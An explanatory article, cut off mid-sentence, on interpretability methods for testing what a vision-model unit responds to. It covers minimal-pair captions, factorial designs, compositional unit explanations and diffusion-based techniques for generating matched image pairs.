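# Testing what a vision neuron responds to with minimally different prompts

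## Vision neurons, prompts and minimal pairs

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into an output such as a label ("labrador") or a list of numbers for other programs to use. It has many layers of small components, each of which responds more strongly to some images than to others. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, try to describe what a given component responds to. One way to test a description is to write captions that differ in a single element, generate an image from each caption with a second model, and compare the component's responses. If the response drops when a rabbit is replaced by a bear and nothing else in the image changes, the rabbit probably contributed to the response.

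### Units, activations and activation maps

A unit is a component of a vision model that returns a number, called its activation, for each image. Many papers call a unit a neuron. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

A convolutional network slides each small filter over the whole image, producing a grid of numbers, one per position. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" for the filter at a single position and "channel" for the filter at every position. People who label a "neuron" in a convolutional network usually mean the channel.

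A unit's activation map is the grid of values it produces over one image. It shows where in the image the unit responds, though more coarsely than the image itself. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation, then keeps only the positions where the value exceeds a threshold T_k. Each unit k has its own threshold, set so that the unit's activation a_k exceeds T_k at 0.5% of positions across all images in the dataset, or P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005. The remaining positions mark the patch of the image to which the unit responds most. This narrows down what the unit might be responding to but doesn't settle it, since a patch over a dog's head contains both eyes and fur.

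Images are easier to compare using one number per image than a whole map, and a common choice is the map's largest value. The unit being tested doesn't have to belong to the original network. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) study features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to re-express a model's internal numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one concept, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Each feature has a value for every patch of the image, and the largest can serve as its value for the whole image, so an experimenter can probe a feature just like a neuron. Chiaburu and colleagues also derive each feature's description from the images that activate it most, which causes problems.

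### What the strongest images leave open

The usual first step in describing a unit is to run a large, fixed collection of images through the model and look at those that activate the unit most, called its dataset exemplars. Nguyen and colleagues give nine as the customary number, while MAIA, an automated agent that runs experiments on vision models, uses fifteen. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave MAIA a tool that fetches the exemplars from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and darkens everything outside the region that activates the unit.

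People are good at finding something that exemplars have in common. Bau and colleagues showed paid raters fifteen highlighted images per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters agreed with a human-written description for 194 of 256 units. But the raters judged only whether the phrase fit the exemplars, and a phrase can fit them without naming what activates the unit.

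Suppose that all fifteen exemplars show a dog on grass. The unit may respond to dogs, or to grass. It may be a conditional unit, which responds to a dog only when there is grass as well, or a polysemantic unit, which responds to either of two unrelated things. All four accounts predict the exemplars equally well. They part company only on images that the list of exemplars does not contain:

| Image | Responds to dogs | Responds to grass | Responds to dogs only with grass | Responds to dogs or grass |
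|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | high | high | high | high |
| Dog on a carpet | high | low | low | high |
| Lawn without a dog | low | high | low | high |

A longer list of dogs on grass would only repeat the top row. The other rows can sometimes be found further down the ranking, among photographs that activate the unit less, but this fails when two things nearly always occur together. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) gives the example of dog eyes, which rarely appear in a photograph without a dog's face around them. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a bird on a branch, and add that the informative image may not exist in the dataset because the space of possible images is so large. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues show units whose exemplars suggest one thing but which may respond to another, including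 one captioned "Baseball—or stripes?"

Exemplars can also be too narrow, because a top-nine list may contain only one of several kinds of image that activate a unit. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. If the car images outranked the animal images, a short list would make the unit look like a car detector.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often exemplars mislead in practice. Ji and colleagues generate a set of images from each proposed label and compute an activation rate, which measures how consistently those images activate the unit strongly. For one unit in the image classifier ResNet-18, the strongest images suggested two labels, "small round beards", with an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 0.98. Across a late layer of a larger classifier, ResNet-50,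 labels from six earlier methods had average rates between 45% and 58%. Ji and colleagues report about 86% for their own method, but it uses generated images to filter out bad labels, which is much the same test as the one used to score it. The figures for the earlier methods are therefore more informative, though some of their shortfall may come from poor generated images and not from wrong labels.

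Neuroscientists who map the brain's visual areas have a similar worry. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) finds that if it assigned brain regions to a concept based on strong activation alone, a large fraction of them would be false positives.

### Making the missing images

An older way to get beyond the dataset is to build an image for the unit from scratch. In activation maximization, the experimenter starts from random noise x_0 and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the activation a:

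x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t

where ε is the size of the step. Left to itself, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly and look like nothing at all. Researchers therefore add constraints that pull the result towards natural images, and *Feature Visualization* points out the price: with a strong constraint, it becomes unclear what in the picture came from the model under study and what came from the constraint. The method is also awkward for the dog on the grass. It yields an image that the unit responds to very strongly, whereas the experimenter wants to know what happens to an ordinary picture of a dog when the grass goes.

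Text-to-image models make that request easy to state because they generate images from written prompts. "A dog on a carpet" is as easy to ask for as "a dog on the grass". Image editors change an existing image according to a written instruction. MAIA uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate images and InstructPix2Pix to edit them. In one example from its documentation, the first tool makes an image of a dog standing on the grass, the second replaces the dog with a lion, and the program reads the unit's activation for both images. How closely the two images otherwise match depends on how the generator and the editor work.

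Vision neurons can respond differently to generated images and photographs. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared photographs of scenes with Stable Diffusion counterparts in the classifier InceptionV3. The generated images produced lower activations in the units relevant to their content. They also brought fewer units up to 80% of the maximum that those units reached on real images. Comparing a generated image of a dog on a carpet with a photograph of a dog on grass would therefore change both the surface and the source of the image, so it is safer to generate both images.

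### The fox, the rabbit and the bear

Two prompts or images that are meant to differ in one element only form a minimal pair. MAIA's documentation contains a compact example, three captions that make two such pairs:

- Caption A: "a fox and a rabbit watch a movie under a starry night sky"
- Caption B: "a fox and a bear watch a movie under a starry night sky"
- Caption C: "a fox and a rabbit watch a movie at sunrise"

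Captions A and B differ in the second animal, while A and C differ in the time of day. An element the experimenter varies this way is called a factor. Suppose a unit activated strongly for A, about as strongly for B and far less for C. The unit would then be more likely to be responding to the night sky than to the rabbit. The fox appears in all three captions, so the comparison could not show whether the activation depends on it.

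A generator is useful for scenes like this because hardly any collection of photographs will include a fox at an open-air cinema, let alone the same fox with a different companion.

Rott Shaham and colleagues released MAIA in April 2024 and published *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. The captions appear in an appendix, in the instructions for the agent's language model, as an example of how to call the image-generating tool. The sample code passes the three captions to the generator, runs the unit on the resulting images and returns an activation and an activation map for each. The instructions for two other tools, one that describes images and one that logs results, use the same captions. The captions aren't part of an experiment on any particular unit, and the paper reports no activations for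 them, so any numbers given for the fox and the rabbit are hypothetical.

### Older uses of the minimal pair

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it means two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat" in English. Swapping one sound for the other changes the word, which shows that English treats them as distinct sounds rather than variants of one. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) trace this use to a 1946 work by Pike and apply the idea to tests of language models.

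The researchers were concerned that a model can do well on a test by exploiting accidents in how people collected the data. They propose contrast sets, which an expert creates by making small changes to a test item that usually change the correct answer. One of their ten datasets asks a model whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. In one example, a sentence about two chow dogs face to face became one about two cats. The model's accuracy on that dataset fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on the altered items, and it answered every item correctly in only 30.1% of the sets. On four other datasets, the researchers tested themselves and their scores fell by at most 6.8 points, so the altered items there were not simply harder.

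Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used altered texts for training as well as testing. They paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive as negative, with no unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes" became "one of the wildest ever scenes", and the rating went from 3 stars to 8. The originals and the rewritten versions together make up counterfactually augmented data. A classifier trained only on the originals scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on rewritten ones, not far above chance. Part of the reason is that words like "horror" and "romantic" tend to appear in negative and positive reviews respectively without making them negative or positive, much as grass tends to appear in pictures of dogs. The editors left such words alone, so each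 appears in both kinds of review in the combined data, and classifiers trained on that data did well on both versions.

The same experiment shows that a text can have more than one "minimal" edit. Two editors revised each review under identical instructions, and the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. Overlap was 42% for the shortest reviews and fell steadily as the texts got longer. A caption of a dozen words leaves less room for disagreement than a film review, but an image contains far more than its caption.

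Rott Shaham and colleagues cite both works as precedents for how they score finished descriptions, not for the fox captions. The parallel is loose in any case. A contrast set comes with correct answers and tests whether the model gives them. But nobody knows a unit's correct activation in advance, and the experimenter compares two images to find out what the unit does. Gardner and colleagues also advise against letting a model's outputs guide the choice of changes, because that would bias the test towards that model's quirks. In tests of a single unit, the experimenter is studying those quirks, and MAIA does look at each result before it writes the next prompt.

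## Choosing what to change and what to keep fixed

### The missing fourth caption

The two factors in the fox captions, the second animal and the time of day, have two values each. That allows four combinations, but MAIA's documentation contains only three. The missing one would be:

- Caption D: "a fox and a bear watch a movie at sunrise"

Adding D gives a two-by-two factorial design, in which each value of one factor appears with each value of the other. Five hypotheses about what a unit responds to then predict five different patterns:

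| The unit responds to | A: rabbit, night | B: bear, night | C: rabbit, sunrise | D: bear, sunrise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The night sky | high | high | low | low |
| A rabbit | high | low | high | low |
| A fox | high | high | high | high |
| A rabbit or the night sky | high | high | high | low |
| A rabbit, but only under a night sky | high | low | low | low |

Without D, the rows for the fox and for the rabbit or the night sky are identical. An experimenter who ran only A, B and C on a rabbit-or-night unit would get three high activations and might conclude that neither factor matters, when both do. The activation stays high because replacing only one factor leaves the other in place, and only D replaces both.

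In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that agricultural trials should vary several factors together rather than one at a time. One advantage is efficiency. With all four fox captions, A against B and C against D both compare the rabbit with the bear, while A against C and B against D both compare night with sunrise. Four images therefore give two comparisons per factor. Getting as many by changing one factor at a time would take six images, two each for A, B and C, and still wouldn't show what happens when both factors change. The same four activations can also be used to estimate the size of each factor's effect.

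Adding D doesn't show whether the unit responds to the fox, because the fox still appears in every caption. Four high activations would fit a fox unit, but also a unit for movie screens or for pairs of animals. The experimenter could also miss that a response to the rabbit depends on the fox, since a unit that responds to a rabbit only when there is a fox beside it would produce high, low, high, low, just as a plain rabbit unit would. To find out, the experimenter has to vary the fox too, perhaps by replacing it with a badger, which brings the number of captions to eight. Each further two-valued factor doubles the number, so ten factors would need 1,024 captions.

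Crossing many factors takes little work when an ordinary program draws the images. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested whether vision networks classify simple patterns by the features that define each class. They crossed three shapes, three layouts and two kinds of outline, which makes 18 combinations. They then sampled 1,000 sets of background values, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes, and drew every set in all 18 combinations. Two images from the same set differ only in the features under test and in whatever follows directly from them. A text-to-image model may change other details too, but an experimenter can still follow the same plan by choosing a base scene and writing a prompt for each combination.

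MAIA sometimes crosses factors, such as breed and background, without a fixed plan. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed tended to appear against a particular background. They asked MAIA to find the units that responded to a single breed whatever the background. MAIA often tested all four breeds in several environments. If most of the labradors are on beaches, this is necessary to tell a unit that responds to labradors from one that responds to beaches.

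### Units that combine concepts

The last two rows of the table describe a polysemantic unit, A OR B, and a conditional unit, A given B, which Rott Shaham and colleagues write as A|B. To test MAIA on units with a known correct description, they built 85 artificial units from a program that finds objects named in a text. Some respond to a single concept, some to either of two ("dog OR instrument"), and some to one concept only when another is present ("dog|leash").

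If only one of its concepts is present, an artificial OR unit returns the program's confidence that it has found that concept. If both are present, it returns the mean of the two values. Suppose the program's confidence is 0.8 for the rabbit and 0.4 for the night sky. A rabbit-or-night unit would then return 0.6 for caption A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C, so adding a night sky to the rabbit would lower the activation. A unit in a trained network might instead add the two contributions or return the larger one. "High" in the table can therefore stand for quite different numbers.

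A conditional unit, "A given B", returns the value and the map for A alone, and only if B is present. One of the artificial units responds to grass given a dog. Its activation map highlights the grass but not the dog, so an experimenter who trusted the map would not think to change the dog. The map does help distinguish "rabbit given night" from "night given rabbit". Both predict high, low, low, low for the four captions, so the activation values can't separate them, but one unit's map highlights the rabbit and the other's highlights the sky.

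An unmet condition may only reduce a unit's response. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built test models for an agent modelled on MAIA. One type of model might detect birds and return its full score only if the bird is on a beach. If the bird is elsewhere, the model multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1, and if there is no bird, it returns a low score. A similar rabbit-given-night unit would give a high activation for A, an intermediate one for C and low ones for B and D. If the factor were close to 1, the unit would be hard to tell from a plain rabbit unit.

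The table leaves out units that an animal in the picture can suppress. Suppose a unit responds to foxes unless there is a bear in the picture. Its pattern would be high, low, high, low, the same as the rabbit unit's, because each of the four captions includes either a rabbit or a bear, but never both. A caption with neither, such as "a fox and a hedgehog", distinguishes the two explanations. If the activation is high, the bear was suppressing the unit, and if it is low, the unit probably needs the rabbit.

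Units of this form seem to exist in trained networks. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection, which gives each unit a single label, by searching for formulas built with AND, OR and NOT. They looked for the formula L whose region in a set of labelled photographs best matches the region N where the unit activates strongly. Their measure of the match is the area the two regions share divided by the area that either covers:

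IoU(N, L) = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|

Mu and Andreas gave one unit the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Of the 128 units they inspected in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, 10 had formulas of this form, "A AND NOT B". They judged that 40 of the 128 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

The share of units that respond to unrelated concepts probably depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. Mu and Andreas considered only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined lower ranges too and, in a sample of the same size, reported that about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. So a caption that gives only a moderate activation may still contain something the unit responds to.

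These formulas are useful sources of hypotheses, but they don't replace the captions. They describe how a unit's activations line up with labels in existing photographs, so they have the same problem with things that always occur together. The match is also loose, with an average IoU of only 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, compared with 0.059 for single labels. The usual search method, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step, can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) found that it did so in 10–40% of cases where concepts overlapped in the image.

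AND in such a formula also differs from "given". La Rosa and Gilpin explain that OR keeps every image position where either concept occurs, while AND keeps only those where both do. A patch can be both water and blue, but hardly any patch is both dog and leash. "Dog AND leash" would match almost nothing, so it would poorly describe a unit that responds to dogs only when they are on a leash. To test for such a condition, an experimenter has to vary the leash.

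An apparent OR also needs checking, because two unlike objects may share a feature. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. Both are foods, so a caption with a loaf of bread would be worth trying before settling on "donuts OR carrots". Mu and Andreas give the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a unit that they think detects vertical rails, a concept their labels did not include. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether units respond to one feature or several. The model's instructions include a warning that a unit may respond to a single feature, such as stripes or curved edges, even if the objects in its top images differ.

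The way to test for a shared feature is to use a third object that has it. For the rails unit, that might be a picket fence. If the fence activates the unit as strongly as the cradle does, "vertical rails" is a better description than a list of the two objects.

### Choosing the replacement

Each replacement for the rabbit has something different in common with it, so each tests a different description of the unit. A hare is nearly the same animal, a cat is small and furry, a bear is furry but large, and a parked car shares almost nothing with a rabbit.

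The cinema scene needs some changes before it can hold all of them. The fox is itself a furry animal, so a unit for animals in general would stay active even if a car replaced the rabbit. Cars don't watch films either, and a generator given that caption might draw a car with eyes. A better base caption is "a rabbit in front of a movie screen under a starry night sky", where each replacement can take the rabbit's place without any other change to the wording. Four descriptions of a unit then make these predictions:

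| In front of the screen | Rabbits only | Long-eared animals | Small furry animals | Any animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | high | high | high | high |
| Hare | low | high | high | high |
| Cat | low | low | high | high |
| Bear | low | low | low | high |
| Parked car | low | low | low | low |

Suppose the experimenter tries the bear and the activation drops. That rules out "any animal" but not the other three descriptions. A drop with the parked car would have ruled out none of the four, although it would have shown that the unit doesn't simply respond to movie screens or night skies. If the activation then stays high with the cat, "small furry animals" is the only description in the table that fits. But "common pets", which isn't in the table, fits too, since it includes rabbits and cats but not bears. Testing the hare would distinguish between the two descriptions, because a hare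 is small and furry but rarely a pet.

Real activations may also fall gradually, with the hare a little below the rabbit and the cat a little below the hare. In that case there is no sharp boundary, and the description should probably be that the unit responds more strongly to rabbits than to similar animals.

A unit's response doesn't always track how similar a replacement is to the original object. Network Dissection labelled one of the units that Mu and Andreas studied "bullring". Their longer formula for it includes tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields, but excludes football fields. If the formula is right, an experimenter who replaced the bullring with a football field would see a drop and take it as support for "bullring". Another who replaced it with a tennis court would see little change and might conclude that the unit responds to all sports grounds. Both descriptions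 would be wrong, even though the comparisons were sound. The formula is also a guess, since its IoU was only 0.17, but it could be tested with several replacements at each level of similarity.

The examples in MAIA's documentation mostly make narrow changes. One replaces a dog on the grass with a lion and another replaces it with a cat, and neither swap could show whether the unit responds to animals in general. The agent's task instructions, however, are to try both general and specific concepts.

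*From Activation to Specificity* uses a language model to propose ten alternatives for each concept, all related to it or likely to appear with it. For human hands, these might include the human body, human legs and robot hands. Robot hands keep the shape of a hand without the skin, while human legs have skin but a different shape. For a person surfing, the alternatives include a man fishing, a beach and a wave, which together cover the person and the setting. The method then scores a brain region against the ten images of alternatives that activate it most. This rule is sensible for a vision unit too, because averaging over many alternatives that are easy to beat, such as a parked car, would make almost any unit look specific.

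### Phrases that change several things at once

Changing one phrase can change several things in the scene. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026), a paper on decoding what people see from brain scans, sets a stricter standard, under which each altered caption must keep the overall scene and change one visual fact. A language model writes twelve altered versions of each caption, four changing an object, four an attribute and four a relation. Replacing the rabbit with a bear comes close to meeting the standard, as would turning a brown rabbit white or moving it from beside the fox to behind it.

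Replacing "under a starry night sky" with "at sunrise" does not. It takes away the stars and the darkness, and it also takes the word "sky" out of the caption, which may lead the generator to show less of the sky. If the activation drops between A and C, any of these could be responsible. Other endings separate them:

| Ending of the caption | Stars | Darkness | The word "sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
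| under a starry night sky | yes | yes | yes |
| under a cloudy night sky | no | yes | yes |
| under a cloudy morning sky | no | no | yes |
| on a starry night | yes | yes | no |
| at sunrise | no | no | no |

Changing a starry night sky to a cloudy one removes the stars and keeps the rest, but also adds clouds. Changing the cloudy night to a cloudy morning then removes the darkness and keeps the clouds. The prompt "On a starry night" drops only the word "sky". No natural outdoor scene has visible stars without darkness, so testing that combination requires something artificial, such as paper stars hanging in daylight. But this would test whether the neuron responds to the shape of a paper star, not to points of light.

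The two-by-two design could use prompts ending in a cloudy night and a cloudy morning instead of the starry night and the sunrise. A difference in the neuron's response would then suggest that it responds to darkness or to the colours and light that go with it. If there were no difference, the stars would be the next thing to test.

Li and colleagues describe a similar confound. Their agent first concluded that a model detected teddy bears better in educational settings. The agent then tested new images, and scores were highest when a child was interacting directly with the bear, whether or not the setting was educational. The classroom prompts had presumably produced images that included children.

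### Wording the captions

According to MAIA's documentation, the agent should ask an image editor to replace something or change its colour rather than "remove" it, for example "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". Rott Shaham and colleagues adopted this rule because their generator and editor sometimes failed to follow instructions, and it reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Replacement also helps when comparing two scenes, because removing the rabbit leaves one animal where there were two, and a unit that responds to pairs of animals would react to that change as well. However, the new object may have its own effect, as the bear did for the fox unit above, so trying more than one replacement is worthwhile.

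A related mistake is to describe an absence by naming the absent thing. The prompt "under a starless night sky" still mentions stars, so a generator may well draw them. *From Activation to Specificity* uses the language model to check that no prompt for an alternative mentions the target concept, and then uses a vision-language model to check that the concept is missing from the image.

The captions in a pair should also match in length and grammar. Captions A and B have thirteen words each and differ in one noun. Caption C has ten, because "at sunrise" is shorter than the phrase it replaces. A generator works from the whole caption, so changing its length or structure can affect parts of the picture unrelated to the time of day. Replacing "at sunrise" with "under a cloudy morning sky" restores the match. The order of the animals should stay the same too, since "a rabbit and a fox" might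 give a different arrangement from "a fox and a rabbit".

An attribute such as colour is safer to test when the animal is alone in the scene. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often had trouble attaching an attribute to the right part of the image, so a caption about a white rabbit and a red fox could produce a white fox.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the same contrast in several base scenes. The fox and the rabbit might watch a movie at the cinema, sit in a rowing boat or wait at a bus stop, with a second version of each scene in which a bear replaces the rabbit. If the activation drops every time, the response to the rabbit does not require the cinema. If it drops only at the cinema, the response also depends on something in that scene, which the experimenter can vary next. This takes two captions per scene, far fewer than testing every combination of elements.

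MAIA once generated an underwater scene that activated a unit more strongly than any dataset exemplar, then stopped testing and gave a description that fitted only that image. Repeating the test in other scenes would have helped. MAIA did better when it tested a unit's response to a bowtie on both a pet and a child. Li and colleagues go further when they check a finished description. They generate one set of images with the suspected attribute and one without it, letting the rest of the scene vary freely within each set. This shows whether the attribute matters across many scenes, but an unnoticed difference between the two sets could produce the same result. Paired captions in varied scenes guard against this better, because the bear always appears in the same setting as the rabbit it replaces.

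## Turning near-identical prompts into near-identical images

Changing "rabbit" to "bear" in a caption puts the bear in the rabbit's setting only if the generator draws that setting the same way both times, and often it doesn't. This matters because the vision model receives only the images, not the captions. Two captions that differ in one word can produce images that also differ in a fox's pose, the size of a screen and the number of stars, and any of these differences could explain a drop in the neuron's activation.

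### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion v1.5, the generator that MAIA uses, is a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to captioned images and trained a network to estimate the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. For caption A, the steps are:

1. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word.
2. A random number generator, started from the seed, fills a grid with noise. The grid is a compressed version of the image, with 64 by 64 positions for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.
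3. The network takes the noisy grid and the caption's vectors and estimates the noise in the grid.
4. A formula known as the sampler uses this estimate to compute a slightly less noisy grid.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, often 20 to 50 times, and a decoder then turns the grid into pixels.

In one common sampler, DDIM, step 4 has two parts. Let z_t be the grid at step t, counting down to 0, let ε̂ be the noise estimate, and let ᾱ_t be a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the noise falls. The sampler first estimates the finished grid:

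ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

It then adds back a little less noise than before:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂

These formulas are deterministic, so the same seed, caption and settings give the same image, at least on the same software and hardware. Some samplers add new noise at every step, but the seed fixes that noise too.

The caption affects the image through ε̂. At each step the network makes one estimate with the caption c and one with an empty caption ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference between them by a factor w, often about 7.5:

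ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + w · [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

This makes the image follow the caption more closely but also magnifies the effect of changing a word. If the images for captions A and B start from the same grid, their first noise estimates differ by w times the difference between the network's outputs for the two captions.

### Why one word can change the whole picture

Part of the divergence begins in the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the vector for each word depends on the words before it, so replacing "rabbit" with "bear" also changes the vectors for later words that both captions share, such as "movie", "starry" and "sky". Only the words before the replacement, "a fox and a", keep their original vectors.

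These vectors influence the image through cross-attention layers. For each position in the grid, a layer computes a weight for every word and outputs the weighted sum of the words' values. In matrix form, the weights are M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and the output is MV, where Q comes from the grid, K and V come from the caption, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The weights for one word across all positions form its cross-attention map, which shows roughly where that word affects the image. Other layers pass information between positions, so a change in the rabbit's corner can spread to the rest of the scene.

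Repeating the steps amplifies small differences, because the first steps largely settle the layout while the grid is still mostly noise, and every later step builds on their result. A bear also takes up more room than a rabbit, so the fox may end up further to the left and the screen may shrink.

In an example from *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023), changing "remote" to "toy" in the caption "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand" may lead Stable Diffusion to also change the child's face, posture and clothes, and the background.

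### What each method holds constant

There are several ways to make the two images more alike:

| Method | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent generation | The rest of the caption | Layout, pose, background, style |
| Shared seed | The caption and the starting noise | Anything the changed word affects during generation |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | The same, plus cross-attention maps for some of the steps | Details, and the layout if few steps share maps |
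| Instruction editing | The source image, as an input to the editor | Anything the editor redraws |
| Rendered scenes | Every parameter except the factor | Direct consequences of the factor |
| Matched photographs | The kind of image, and approximately its embedding | Anything the embedding doesn't capture |

Generating the two images independently gives the least closely matched pairs. Differences in layout may average out over many images, but they remain within a single pair. MAIA's text-to-image tool takes only a list of captions, so the agent can't set the seed.

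Using the same seed for both images removes one source of variation and takes no extra computation. But it fixes only the starting point of generation, and the images can diverge from the first step onwards.

Prompt-to-Prompt, which Hertz and colleagues introduced in 2022, intervenes while the network removes the noise. The program generates the image for caption A and stores its cross-attention maps. It then generates the image for caption B from the same noise, using the stored maps M with the new caption's values V. The values for "bear" therefore go to the same parts of the image as the values for "rabbit" did. The method is simplest when the captions line up word for word, as A and B do. When they differ in length, as A and C do, the program can reuse only the maps for words that appear in both.

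The program shares maps from the first step because the layout settles early. The experimenter has to decide when to stop sharing them. Sharing for most of the process keeps the scene stable but may force the bear into the rabbit's outline or leave something that still looks like a rabbit. Sharing for only a few steps lets the bear take a different shape but also lets the background change.

Instruction editing starts from a finished image and a request such as "replace the rabbit with a bear". InstructPix2Pix, which Brooks, Holynski and Efros released in 2022, is a diffusion model that takes the source image as an extra input. They trained it largely on image pairs made with Prompt-to-Prompt, so it learned from that method's approximate edits. One setting controls how strongly the result follows the source image, and another controls how strongly it follows the instruction. Raising the first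 preserves more of the scene, but the requested change may then not appear.

Newer editors are larger and follow longer instructions. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares the Max and Pro versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 with versions of Google's Nano Banana, OpenAI's GPT-Image and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. FLUX.2 can generate images as well as edit them. Its network processes the words, the source image and the noisy new image together and has no separate cross-attention layers, so Prompt-to-Prompt would need adapting. Like InstructPix2Pix, FLUX.2 generates a whole new image with the source as a guide, so any pixel may change unless the user masks the area to edit and copies the rest from the original.

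Comparing a generated image with its edited version can also mislead, because a unit might respond to traces the editor leaves in only one of them. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making two edited versions of a neutral image of a person, one happy and one sad. An experimenter could likewise start with an image of a fox and a hedgehog, then replace the hedgehog with a rabbit in one copy and a bear in the other.

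Rendered scenes offer much tighter control, because an ordinary program draws exactly what its parameters specify. In Lovering and Pavlick's pairs, even the total area covered by shapes and the distances between them match, except where the factor being varied changes them. In another version of their data, colour was one more parameter to hold fixed. But the images contain only rectangles, ovals and polygons, and a unit that responds to fur may hardly react to any of them. A 3D program could render a rabbit and a bear, but someone would have to model the animals, and the results might not look like the photographs the vision model was trained on.

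Matched photographs have the opposite strengths. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examine whether 46 vision models represent a change, such as two becoming three, in the same way for handwritten digits as for raised fingers. No one can photograph the same handwritten "2" as a "3", so they look for the closest available pairs. Let e_k be the embeddings of the images that show a two, meaning the lists of numbers the model produces for them, and e'_k those of the images that show a three. The program searches for the one-to-one pairing π that makes the total distance as small as possible:

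π* = argmin_π Σ_k ‖e_k − e'_π(k)‖

Both images in a pair are of the same kind, so a digit is never matched with a hand. The method assumes that images with similar embeddings differ only in the concept being tested, and not in other features such as the slant or thickness of the handwriting. This is risky when testing single units, because the embeddings come from the model under study. If its final layer discards stroke thickness, two matched digits may differ greatly in thickness, and a unit in an earlier layer may respond to that difference. The method also needs suitable photographs to exist, so it can't test scenes that are unlikely to have been photographed, such as a fox at the cinema.

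For most questions about animals and settings, that leaves Prompt-to-Prompt or an editor, followed by some way of discarding the bad pairs.

### From one caption to a selected pair

Le and colleagues built such a process to create COCO-Counterfactuals, a set of paired captions and images. They started with 25,014 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people.

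The program first changes the caption. It hides each noun in turn, and a language model predicts the ten most probable replacements. The program keeps only the replacements that are nouns, then uses a model to score how similar each new caption is to the original. It keeps captions that score between 0.8 and 0.91, which excludes both near-synonyms and unrelated subjects. From these it selects the one that another language model, GPT-2, rates as the most natural text. This produced 24,508 pairs of captions.

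For each pair of captions, the program then generates 100 pairs of images with Prompt-to-Prompt. The parameter p, which sets how many steps share attention weights, is chosen at random between 0.1 and 0.9 for each pair of images. Le and colleagues took this idea from Brooks and colleagues, who had found that different changes need different amounts of sharing. For example, swapping a rabbit for a bear may change the layout more than swapping a remote for a toy.

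The next step filters the 2.45 million image pairs using CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP's similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a smaller angle gives a higher score. Both images in a pair must score at least 0.2 with their own captions. Of the 24,508 caption pairs, 17,410 had at least one image pair that passed, while for the other 29%, all hundred image pairs failed.

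A fixed threshold is a weak test when the captions are nearly identical. An image of a fox and a rabbit at the cinema matches most of caption B, so it might well score above 0.2 even without a bear. A stricter rule would also require each image to match its own caption better than the other caption.

If several image pairs pass, the program chooses the one with the highest directional similarity. Let C_o and C_c be the original and changed captions, I_o and I_c their images, and E_T and E_I CLIP's encoders for text and images. The change in the captions is ΔT = E_T(C_c) − E_T(C_o), and the change in the images is ΔI = E_I(I_c) − E_I(I_o). The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

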